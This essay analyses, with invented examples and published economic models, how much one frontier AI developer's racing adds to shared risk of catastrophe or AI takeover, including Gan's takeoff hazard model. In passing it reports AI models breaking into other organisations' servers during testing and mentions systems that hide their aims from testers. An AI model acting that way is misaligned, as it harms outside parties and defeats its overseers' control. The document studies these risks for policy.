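# How much one AI developer's racing adds to shared catastrophe risk

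## Catastrophe as a harm that all developers share

A handful of companies, called frontier developers, build AI systems at or near the most capable level of the day. People inside several of them say such systems could escape human control, with disastrous results. The companies compete for customers, staff and investment, so each has reasons to move faster than it would without rivals. Economists and AI researchers call that extra speed racing. How much does one developer's racing add to the chance of a catastrophe, and how much of that added risk does the developer have any reason to consider? Economists studied a similar question about pollution long before AI, and most of their vocabulary applies here.

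### Public bads and externalities

In a valley town where some households heat with wood, a family that burns damp logs gets a warm house, and its smoke drifts over everyone. The family breathes some of the smoke too, but most of the harm falls on other people. A harm that one party causes and others bear is called an externality. The smoky air itself is a public bad, a harm that reaches everyone however well they behaved, including the neighbour who bought a heat pump.

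Losing control over AI would be an extreme public bad. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, defines a takeover as AI systems deciding what happens on Earth in place of humans. If a firm that skipped testing built a system that took over, the firm with the strictest testing would also lose its business, and its staff would also lose their say over their own lives.

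So far, the harm from misbehaving AI systems has fallen mostly on outsiders. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, in The New Indian Express, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI revealed its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues that a more capable swarm of agents with a similar level of misalignment (a tendency to pursue goals its developers did not intend) could have done catastrophic damage. He wants every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it.

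In the textbook externality, a third party bears the whole cost. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts this with a race to artificial general intelligence, where a catastrophe would harm all the racers alike. In that paper's model, the shared harm does not make developers more careful. Every player's payoff includes the same loss, so it cancels out of the comparison that determines when to deploy, and a larger catastrophe does not slow anyone. Results differ in other models, and they depend largely on whether a developer thinks its own choice changes the odds of catastrophe.

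### Total risk, added risk, and the part a developer counts

People arguing about racing often confuse three quantities. Total risk is the probability of an AI catastrophe, whoever causes it. Added risk is how much one developer's choice changes total risk, compared with what would happen if it chose otherwise. The third quantity is the part of the added risk that the developer considers when it decides, either because it would bear some of the loss itself or because it cares about other people's losses.

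Speeding up can add far more to the world's expected loss than to the developer's own. Suppose, using invented numbers, that total risk is 20 percent if a developer keeps its pace and 21 percent if it speeds up. Suppose also that a catastrophe would destroy things worth 1,000 units to the world, of which the developer's own stake is 1 unit. The extra percentage point of risk then adds 10 units to the world's expected loss and 0.01 to the developer's. If arriving earlier is worth 0.05 units to the developer, it benefits on balance from speeding up, but the world's added expected loss is 200 times the value of arriving earlier.

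Now suppose the developer cares about the whole 1,000 units, but its speed-up raises total risk by only a thousandth of a percentage point, perhaps because its rivals already run near-identical systems. The expected loss it counts is again 0.01, so it again gains by speeding up. The expected loss to the world is also only 0.01, so the decision is hard to call reckless.

Racing can be rational for each developer and bad for all only if each gains privately from speed and the expected harm it takes into account is too small to outweigh that gain. That harm can be small because the developer adds little risk, or because it adds a lot and ignores most of the harm. Liability for the full damage would stop a developer that ignores most of the harm, but not one that adds little risk and already counts all the harm it adds. If racing is bad for all even when each developer adds little risk, the harm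 must come from several developers' choices taken together. For example, if any one of five careless firms is enough to cause a catastrophe, restraint by one achieves almost nothing, but restraint by all five achieves a great deal.

How much of the potential harm a developer ignores depends partly on whose losses are counted. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which a catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's stake, but each lab weighs only its own. With three equal labs, each counts a third of the loss that its speed imposes on the industry. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calls the part each lab ignores the hazard externality. Each lab would count a smaller share of the total loss if the model included customers and everyone else outside the labs. But a company need not care only about its own stake, and one whose leaders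 fear for their families may count more of the loss than its finances would suggest.

How much risk a company adds also depends on what it is compared with. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) restates Anthropic's founding argument that a careful company can lower the overall risk from AI below what it would be without the company. Other firms would copy its published safety techniques, and its recruits would press them to match its practices. That would make the company's added risk negative. But a company can reduce risk compared with a world without it and still add risk by going faster than it needs to. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that leading the field gives a company more influence over the others but also accelerates the field.

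### From a monthly hazard to a probability

Risk that builds up over time is easier to handle as a rate. The hazard is the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. Adding the hazard up over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of a catastrophe during that period is

P = 1 − e^(−H).

Gan gives the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month lasting a year. The cumulative hazard is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because the later months add risk only if no catastrophe has already happened.

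The calculation uses cumulative hazards because, unlike probabilities, they can be added across developers. If two developers each contribute a cumulative hazard of 0.12, the sum is 0.24 and the total risk is about 21 percent, which is less than twice the 11.3 percent risk from one developer alone. The gap widens as the background risk grows. In the table, one developer's speed-up adds the same cumulative hazard of 0.12 in three different cases. The 25 and 75 percent rows use the lower and upper scenario inputs in Gan's model, which are assumptions and not measurements.

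| Total risk without the speed-up | Total risk with it | Added risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.3% | 11.3 |
| 25% | 33.5% | 8.5 |
| 75% | 77.8% | 2.8 |

In every row, the speed-up removes the same 11.3 percent of the remaining chance of safety, but a developer in the last row could truthfully say that its speed-up adds less than three percentage points to total risk. A small increase in percentage points can mean either that the developer does little harm or that the other developers have left little chance of safety to remove.

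### Two games

Writers on AI racing often use the prisoner's dilemma to describe it. Two players each choose between holding back and pressing ahead, and each does better by pressing ahead, whatever the other does. But when both make this sensible choice, they end up worse off than if both had held back.

In a stag hunt, by contrast, two hunters can bring down a stag only if both stay at their posts, while either can catch a hare alone. Each hunter does best to stay if they expect the other to stay, and to chase a hare if they expect the other to leave, so both staying and both leaving are stable outcomes.

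To cooperate, players in a prisoner's dilemma need something that changes the payoffs, such as an enforceable rule, because each side gains by breaking a promise even if the other keeps its own. Players in a stag hunt mostly need good evidence that the other side will cooperate.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a working paper written with AI assistance, treats AI development as a form of the prisoner's dilemma. It draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's extension of the dilemma to many players, where the pull towards defection grows with their number because each player's restraint brings a smaller benefit while the temptation to defect stays the same.

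*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) suggests that the level of danger determines which game developers are playing. It models two firms that can each change speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, racing is the equilibrium and lasting joint restraint, or pacing, is not. If it is high, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is. In between, both are equilibria, as in a stag hunt, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

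In the low-hazard case, racing need not be a dilemma for the firms, because in this model their profits rise when both advance together. Racing could still be terrible for everyone else. The model leaves out losses to society, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they took those losses into account.

### The developers and their estimates

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Nvidia mainly supplies chips, while the other five, all American, compete chiefly on models. Gan points out that the accord sets no limit on how fast any of them may develop AI.

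Other counts of developers are lower or higher. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier and that the others will struggle to catch up. Gan's calibration has three labs. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how a company plans to manage the risks of more capable models. According to *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, nine of 12 leading companies set thresholds for caution and then moved them as competitive pressure mounted.

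The heads of these companies have said more about the pace of AI development than about the probability of catastrophe. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in September that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called pacing the right path. Elon Musk of xAI replied to Amodei's essay with "Dario is right." Meanwhile, major AI companies have kept investing heavily in more capable systems, as Outlook India notes in *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

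Amodei, too, has put the chance of a catastrophic or even existential outcome at 25 percent, according to a brief item in the Ukrainian trade press, ITnews' *CEO Anthropic оцінив ймовірність катастрофи від ШІ у 25%* (2026). The figure is often repeated, but this is a thin source for it. In his November essay, he rejects the assumption behind such figures, that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, and says that the right choices can make the risks very small.

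Slightly less senior people have been blunter. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, estimates a greater than 10 percent chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He wrote this the week a colleague, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing recklessly. Among AI researchers more widely, the median answer in an AI Impacts survey is about 10 percent. That figure is second-hand, cited in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation long alarmed about AI. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the talk of takeover is overblown and worries more about a few companies controlling the technology.

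None of these percentages comes from data on past catastrophes, since no such catastrophe has happened. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a figure like Hubinger's sounds scientific and lends authority to a guess. She is right about where the numbers come from, but they are still evidence of what insiders believe, and developers act on their beliefs when they choose their speed. The figures are hard to compare because Hubinger's is about extinction within ten years, Amodei's covers any catastrophic outcome, and Christiano's are about loss of control.

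Christiano's estimates are the most useful for thinking about speed because he gives more than one. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, in September he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three, and he calls these estimates subjective. They imply a hazard of about 0.34 percent a month in the first year and 0.5 percent a month in the next two, so he expects the danger to grow. In November he said that if the laboratories build as fast as they can, the chance of a takeover is roughly a coin flip. That corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 0.69, compared with 0.16 for his three-year estimate.

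The difference between 15 and 50 percent is not a reliable estimate of the risk that racing adds, because he gave the two figures two months apart and stated no time limit for the 50 percent figure. Even a reliable estimate would cover the risk that all the laboratories add together. Dividing it among them requires a view on whether the danger comes from the single most advanced system, the least careful developer, or the sum of everyone's work.

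## How the source of the danger decides what one developer adds

An extra developer can add a third of the total risk, almost none of it, or less than none, depending on how a catastrophe would come about. Some disasters could start at any company. Others could come only from the company that builds a decisive system first, or from whichever system is the most capable in the world at the time. Companies that all build their systems in the same way might also fail together. Each case has its own formula for total risk. The example firms and risks below are invented unless the text names the model they come from.

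### Any developer can cause it

Suppose each developer's systems carry their own chance of causing a catastrophe, and one developer's good luck is no guide to another's. The world stays safe only if every developer's systems stay safe, so total risk is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

where p₁ is one developer's own risk, p₂ another's, and so on. Three firms at 1 percent each give 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97 percent. Two of them would give 1.99 percent, so the third adds 0.98 of a percentage point, about a third of the total.

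With risks that small, dividing the total by the number of firms gives a fair estimate of what each one adds. This method fails when the risks are large. A firm adds its own risk multiplied by the chance that none of its rivals causes a catastrophe, and that chance shrinks as the rivals' risks grow. Suppose the same 1 percent firm has two rivals at 40 percent each. Both rivals stay safe in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent of cases, and the firm's own safety matters only in those cases. The firm therefore adds 0.36 of a percentage point, rather than a full point, to a total that is already 64 percent.

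Misuse fits this structure well. If someone uses an AI model to design a pathogen, or steals a model and removes its safeguards, it hardly matters whether the market leader or the fourth-place company developed the model, as long as it is capable enough. The structure also fits a system that escapes control at one company but is not strong enough to stop other companies' systems from escaping later.

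Cumulative hazards also add up across developers in this structure, which Gan uses to model his race. In his main version, he splits a fixed amount of hazard evenly among however many labs there are, so a fourth lab moving at the common speed adds no danger by itself. Total risk still rises from 53 percent with two racing labs to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five, but only because labs race harder when there are more of them. These percentages come from scenario inputs rather than measurements, and Gan warns that splitting the hazard this way does not estimate how an extra lab affects physical risk.

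Gan's alternative version gives each lab a fixed hazard regardless of how many others exist. Three labs at full speed produce the 75 percent scenario, so each has a cumulative hazard of 0.46, or a 37 percent chance of catastrophe if it were the only lab. If speeds stayed the same, a second lab would add 23 percentage points and a third 15. But speeds change in the model, and with more than three labs, each may do less research than before. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five.

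A careless firm might add more than its own risk if it lowers everyone's standards. *Competitively Irresponsible*, a 2025 paper, models several players with a dangerous technology. Tighter restrictions make a catastrophe less likely but leave a player weaker in the contest that follows. In any equilibrium where players do not randomise, they all have the same level of restrictions, and the preferences of the most reckless player alone determine which levels can last. A newcomer more reckless than everyone else could therefore raise the risk at every other firm.

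### Only the first to arrive matters

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, assume that the first true AI will be so powerful that only the safety of the team that builds it counts. If a careless team gets there first, the precautions of the others are irrelevant. If a careful team gets there first, the carelessness of the others is irrelevant too. Total risk is then each firm's chance of winning times its own risk, summed over all the firms:

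P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

where w₁ is the chance that the first firm on the list wins, and the chances add up to one.

Suppose three firms are equally likely to win. One is cautious and carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, while its two rivals carry 20 percent each. Total risk is the average, 16.7 percent. If the cautious firm hurries and gains 5 points of winning chance from its rivals, total risk falls to 16.2 percent because a safer firm is now more likely to win. But hurrying may mean less testing. If it raises the firm's own risk from 10 to 12 percent, total risk rises to 16.9 percent. An increase of about 1.3 points in the firm's own risk is enough to cancel the benefit of its five-point gain in winning chance.

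If the firm dropped out and its rivals carried on as before, total risk would be 20 percent. Its presence therefore lowers the risk by 3.3 points, which is the kind of benefit Amodei claims for a careful company. The benefit depends on the firm being more careful than its rivals. All three firms can believe this of themselves, but at least two must be mistaken. If the firm is wrong and all three are at 20 percent, gaining 5 points of winning chance does nothing for safety, and if hurrying pushes its own risk up to 22 percent, the total rises by almost 0.8 of a point.

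Armstrong and his co-authors modeled where the firms' own risks come from. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s builds its AI first, and its project ends in disaster with probability 1 − s. A disaster is worth 0 to every team. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to everyone else, where e stands for enmity, or how much teams mind losing. In Bova, Müller and Harack's *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which extends the model, an enmity of 0.4 means that a team sees a rival's victory as 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

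Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, since the prize is worth having only if the project succeeds. On the other side, the team faces an extra ε chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one in n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), so

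P = 1 − μ/(en)

whenever μ is smaller than en. If μ is larger, every team chooses complete safety. With μ and e both set to 1, total risk is 50 percent for two teams, 67 percent for three and 80 percent for five. The percentages depend entirely on the chosen values of μ and e.

In this equilibrium all the teams have the same safety level, so the risk is the same whichever one wins. The whole increase from 50 to 80 percent comes from every team cutting its precautions as the field grows. If only one team cuts its precautions, the risk rises much less. With three teams, a 3-point cut in one team's safety raises total risk by about 1 point.

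If the teams know one another's capabilities, however, the strongest team always wins and takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.5, the winner's safety is 0.5 and total risk is 50 percent. If the runner-up were slightly more capable and the lead only 0.4, total risk would be 60 percent. The runner-up would still lose, but it would have added 10 percentage points to total risk by making the winner less cautious. So the losers can add risk even when only the winner's safety counts.

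Adding teams can make the race safer when capability matters far more than risk-taking. If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams have no need to cut corners, and a larger field makes a weak team less likely to win. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, the model gives a total risk of 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five. At μ = 1, where capability matters less, moving from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent.

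*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) replaces the random capabilities with a budget that each firm divides between speed and safety as it races to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In this model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts them towards speed and raises the chance of doom once someone builds AGI. If the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

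Some models of AI races limit the harm from a disaster to particular developers, so their results do not transfer easily to a catastrophe that everyone shares. In Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), the chance of a disaster grows each time the winning team skips safety steps, but only the teams that took risks lose their gains, so a careless rival can hurt a safe team only by beating it. In the game used in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies both build up risk over at least five rounds, but only the one that finishes ahead, or both if they tie, may suffer the setback. These models suit a product scandal or an expensive accident better than a loss of control over AI.

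The winner-only structure fits a takeover by a system so far ahead that nothing built later could undo or repeat what it did. It could also fit less drastic disasters. Bova and colleagues point out that a disaster followed by a complete ban on the technology would leave every firm with nothing, as the model requires. Neither has happened, so the case for this structure rests on theory about how large a decisive lead could be. If a takeover attempt failed, or the winner could not prevent later accidents elsewhere, the structure in which any developer can cause a catastrophe would apply again.

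### Counting developers one at a time

An example from an online argument about "marginal risk" shows how quickly each developer's contribution can shrink. Three developers each have an independent 80 percent chance of reaching AI capable of killing everyone, and each has a 10 percent chance of aligning it well enough that it does not. The outcome depends on the first developer to reach that level, because a well-aligned system would stop dangerous ones from appearing later.

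The chance that at least one of the three developers succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 percent. If at least one does, the chance of disaster is 90 percent, so the total risk is 89.28 percent. The total risk is 86.4 percent with two developers and 72 percent with one.

| Developers | Total risk | Added by the latest one, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 |
| 3 | 89.28% | 2.88 |

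The third developer adds risk only when the other two both fail to reach the dangerous level, which happens 4 percent of the time. Any of the three can be counted as the third, so removing any one of them lowers total risk by 2.88 percentage points. The three reductions add up to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the risk that the developers create together, and people disagree about how much blame that leaves for each. A lone developer facing a 72 percent chance of disaster would have every reason to stop, while the same developer in a field of three might see no point in stopping.

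The result assumes that a well-aligned winner protects everyone. Without that assumption, each developer would pose an independent 72 percent risk of catastrophe. The second developer would add 20.2 percentage points and the third 5.6, for a total of 97.8 percent.

It also depends on the newcomer being no better than the others at aligning its system. If the third developer had an even chance of success, its joining would lower total risk from 86.4 to 76 percent. With only a 19 percent chance, it would leave the total unchanged. These figures leave out any extra haste that a third competitor might provoke in the other two.

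### Only the most advanced system matters

A catastrophe may depend on how far the best AI in the world has outrun people's ability to control it, and not on how many companies have something nearly as good. In Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model, the danger depends on how far the capability frontier, the higher of the firms' capabilities A₁ and A₂, has moved beyond a safety threshold, X:

D = max(A₁, A₂) − X.

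There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard grows or stays the same as the distance D increases.

Suppose two firms start at the safety threshold, and advances in safety knowledge raise that threshold half as fast as a racing firm progresses. Suppose also that each month of full-speed progress by which the frontier exceeds the threshold adds 0.2 percentage points to the monthly hazard. After a year of racing, the frontier is six months of progress past the threshold. The average gap over the year is three months, so the cumulative hazard is 12 × 3 × 0.002 = 0.072, and the total risk is 6.9 percent. The risk is the same whether one firm races or both do, because one racing firm is enough to set the frontier. If both firms keep pace with safety knowledge, the risk is zero.

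A firm's racing therefore adds either 6.9 points of risk or none, depending entirely on whether the other firm races. If both race, each can correctly claim that its own speed adds nothing, even though the risk is 6.9 points higher than if neither raced. A follower's speed also adds nothing directly until it takes the lead, after which every further month of progress counts fully toward the risk.

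The same logic limits what a leader can achieve by stopping. If a leader with a four-month advantage pauses while its rival keeps racing, the frontier stands still for four months, and then the rival starts to advance it. During those four months, safety gains two months' worth of progress. Capabilities that already exceed the threshold keep producing risk during a pause until safety catches up.

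This structure fits dangers that come only from the most capable AI systems, such as the first system able to hide its aims from its testers. Once safety researchers have learned to deal with such a system, a rival's version a few months later may pose little threat.

That relies on the rival learning too. Fudenberg and Koh give both firms the same safety threshold, but a follower that ignores published safety work could be further above its own threshold than the leader is above its own. The follower's system would then be the most dangerous but not the most advanced. Followers can also push the frontier forward if their discoveries reach the leader. In a version of Gan's model where every lab publishes its capability findings at once, all labs work from one shared frontier and the pace depends on their average effort, so with three labs, each one's research counts for a third.

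### All developers use the same flawed technique

Frontier developers train large neural networks in broadly similar ways. If the approach itself has a hidden flaw, their systems might all fail for the same reason, and adding another company would be like rolling the same die again and getting the same number. Let q be the chance of a fatal flaw in the common technique, and let r₁, r₂ and so on be the risks that each firm adds through mistakes of its own. Then

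P = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₙ).

If three firms would each carry a 10 percent risk alone and their failures are independent, total risk is 27.1 percent. If the whole 10 percent comes from a flaw they share, total risk is 10 percent however many firms there are. If the shared flaw accounts for 8 of each firm's 10 points and the rest is independent, total risk is 13.9 percent. The first firm adds 10 points, the second 2.0 and the third 1.9.

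Under this formula, an extra firm that uses the common technique carefully adds very little risk. But a firm that makes a new mistake of its own adds nearly all the risk that mistake creates, because its rivals' care cannot protect the world from it.

Some evidence suggests that language models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. In a larger set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options, pairs matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

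As expected, models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Google's text-unicorn and a model from Writer, another AI company, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. If the pattern extends to dangerous failures, the leading systems would be the most likely to fail together.

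The same thing happens with predictions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions correlate at between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Overlapping training data, similar use of human feedback and a common basic architecture might all contribute. The models may also have seen the answers to some questions in training.

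These studies make a shared flaw plausible, but they cannot supply a value for q. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models can agree because a question is easy or hard for everyone, even if neither model depends on the other. How surprising their agreement looks varies drastically with the baseline that researchers choose. Kim and colleagues avoid part of the problem by counting only wrong answers, but a question that misleads most test-takers would still produce matching errors. Giving a wrong answer on a multiple-choice test is also very different from escaping from a data centre.

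Similar technology may also change how firms behave. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that as firms' technologies become more alike, the firms become more likely to deploy too early to be first. They also find an opposing effect, because a firm may wait and learn from its rivals' experiments. If the developers' systems share a flaw, every developer could learn from an early accident that the world survives.

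### The same firm under each structure

The cautious firm from the race example shows how far the answers can differ. Its risk is 10 percent, and each of its two rivals has a risk of 20 percent. Hurrying raises the firm's risk to 12 percent and its chance of arriving first from 33 to 38 percent. In the third row, the firm stays behind a leader whose system carries a 20 percent risk. In the last two rows, the rivals fail together, and the firm at its usual pace fails only when they do.

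| How the catastrophe arises | Total risk without the firm | With the firm at its usual pace | With the firm in a hurry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any developer can cause it | 36.0% | 42.4% | 43.7% |
| Only the first to arrive matters | 20.0% | 16.7% | 16.9% |
| Only the most advanced system matters | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Common flaw, and haste exposes the firm to more of it | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
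| Common flaw, and haste causes a new mistake | 20.0% | 20.0% | 21.8% |

A firm's presence in the race raises the risk of catastrophe if any developer can cause one, but lowers it if only the winner can. Hurrying raises the risk in both cases.

Real incidents do not yet settle which row applies. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models show that trouble can start at more than one developer, which counts against the view that only a single leading company is dangerous. They are less useful for deciding whether the dangers are separate, because similar misbehavior could come from two independent mistakes or from the same problem at both companies. Amodei's advice to treat the Hugging Face break-in as one's own makes most sense if all the companies have the same problem.

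A developer that does not know which structure applies can still make a rough estimate by weighting each one by how likely it seems. Suppose that hurrying raises the cautious firm's own risk by only one point, to 11 percent. Total risk then falls by about 0.1 of a point if only the first developer to arrive can cause a catastrophe, but rises by 0.64 of a point if any developer can. If those are the only two possibilities, the firm would need to be about 85 percent sure of the first for hurrying to lower the expected risk.

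## How much risk a month of speed adds

Speed adds risk partly because safety researchers learn more every month about how to test and control AI systems. A developer that builds a dangerous system a month sooner has a month less of that research to draw on. Waiting has a downside too, because existing systems keep running in the meantime. Gan models both effects and calculates how much a month of delay is worth. He assumes the catastrophe probabilities for each scenario rather than measuring them, but the model shows which assumptions matter.

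### The takeoff model

The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI systems can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when they surpass human scientists in every field. Capability, F, runs from 0 to 1 over this period. Gan assumes the danger ends when F reaches 1, for instance because a system that capable, if still under control, could help align its successors.

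Progress depends on compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. At full speed, each lab spends 50 percent of its compute on capability research, 5 percent on safety research and the rest on serving customers. Compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do. Quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. But better models also help with the research, so at F = 1 the same compute produces ten times as much progress as at F = 0. A full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months, with about 15 months for the first half of the capability scale and about three for the second.

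Safety knowledge, S, grows by 0.086 units a month. A year adds 1.03 units, which cuts the hazard at every later capability level to 36 percent of what it would have been. The monthly hazard is

λ = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S).

Here h is the state hazard, the monthly danger from having a system of a given capability in use. A system able to break into other companies' servers might do so in any month it runs. The second term, k × speed, is the step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It builds up with each unit of capability gained. A lab that goes from F = 0.4 to F = 0.5 in two months takes the same step as one that needs six, but with four fewer months to learn about safety.

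At full speed, the two hazards each contribute half of a cumulative hazard of 1.39, which gives the 75 percent scenario. Three quarters of that total comes in the last three months.

### What one more month is worth

The value of a month is how much cumulative hazard falls, per month of delay, if all the labs cut their research a little and arrive slightly later. In the 75 percent scenario, at full speed, it is 0.083, or 8.3 percent a month. The extra safety knowledge lowers cumulative hazard by about 0.108, and the longer exposure to existing systems raises it by about 0.026.

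Suppose all the labs stop capability research for a year at the start of the takeoff, while safety research continues and compute stays fixed. The early systems add about 0.018 to cumulative hazard during the freeze, but the year's learning cuts the hazard still ahead from 1.39 to 0.49. The total is 0.51, which means a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent without the freeze.

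If the researchers learned nothing during the freeze, nothing would offset the 0.028 added by the early systems, and the risk would rise to 75.7 percent. The value of a month can therefore be negative. In Gan's calibration without any safety learning, it is negative at every research speed, and neither a racing lab nor the industry as a whole would have a reason to slow down.

With a full-speed risk of 25 percent, the value of a month is 1.7 percent, about a fifth of its value when the risk is 75 percent. The two cases differ less in percentage points. If all the labs arrive a month later, total risk falls from 75 to about 72.8 percent, or from 25 to about 23.7 percent. Each of the three labs carries a third of the hazard, so if only one arrives a month later, total risk falls by about 0.7 points from 75 percent, or 0.4 points from 25 percent.

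Labs have to cut research a lot to arrive a few months later. In the model, the length of the takeoff in months, T, depends on the percentage of compute that goes to research, x:

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50/x).

At x = 50 this gives 18 months, and at x = 25 it gives 22.1. Halving research delays arrival by only about four months, because the slower labs reach each later stage with more compute. Total risk falls from 75 to 65.9 percent.

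### Where the numbers come from

Gan takes his main inputs from *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It proposes a safety-case regime, in which outside assessors estimate the risk each company creates and the government caps it. The group says it is highly uncertain and offers its figures "for the sake of example". In its example, a full-speed takeoff would last a year and a half and carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The regime could cut that chance to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China.

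With three companies, the group calculates a risk of roughly 1 percent per company per month, and calls even that enormously high. By comparison, the US Federal Aviation Administration tolerates a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

Gan attributes the whole drop in risk from 75 to 40 percent to a 12-month pause, and chooses the rate of safety learning that produces it. He calls this a modeling assumption, and it largely determines how much each month changes the risk. Dividing the fall in cumulative hazard, from 1.39 to 0.51, by 12 months gives 7.3 percent a month without using the rest of the model.

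But the AI Futures Project does not say that delay alone would cause the drop. It expects its regime to push companies to use safer but more expensive designs, monitor AI agents more closely, and withdraw a model caught misbehaving. If those measures cause part of the drop, a month of delay by itself is worth less than 8.3 percent.

The 25 percent case does not test this assumption. Gan takes the 25 percent from the Samotsvety group's 2022 forecast of AI takeover by 2100, then assumes that a 12-month pause would lower it to 10 percent. That would remove the same proportion of the hazard as before, so one month again removes about 6 percent of the total.

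The value of a month of delay also depends on the length of the takeoff. A month is worth 10.4 percent if the same 75 percent risk is spread over 36 months, but only about 4.6 percent if it is spread over nine, because each month spent alongside existing systems is then more dangerous. The median forecasts Gan cites for the takeoff range from nine to 18 months, with a long tail of much slower cases.

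There are few other estimates of what delay is worth, and most come from the same people. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Rodriguez and Cox report that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks loss of control is more likely than not under current race conditions. They report that he still sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe under his group's Plan A, a verified deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until about 2040.

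If "more likely than not" means at least 50 percent, cumulative hazard falls by at least 0.53 over something like a decade, or about 0.4 percent a month. That is far below 8.3 percent, but the figures may not conflict, because later months of delay are worth less than the first ones. In Gan's model, once the labs have stretched the takeoff to 69 months, another month is worth only 0.25 percent. By contrast, lengthening the takeoff from 18 to 30 months, which happens if all the labs cut research to 7.7 percent of compute, lowers the risk from 75 to 47 percent. Plan A would also make companies publish their training research, so its 0.4 percent a month does not measure the effect of delay alone.

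### Early months and late months

The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late in the takeoff than early, because going too fast is more dangerous then and the AI systems are capable enough to help with safety research. The group dislikes fixed limits on research compute partly because most of the delay from such limits comes at lower capability levels.

Gan's calibration implies the opposite. In his equations, with compute held fixed, a one-month freeze at the start lowers cumulative hazard by about 0.11. The same freeze three quarters of the way up the capability scale raises it by about 0.12, because a system that powerful is dangerous every month it stays in use, and most of the hazard that new knowledge could reduce has already passed.

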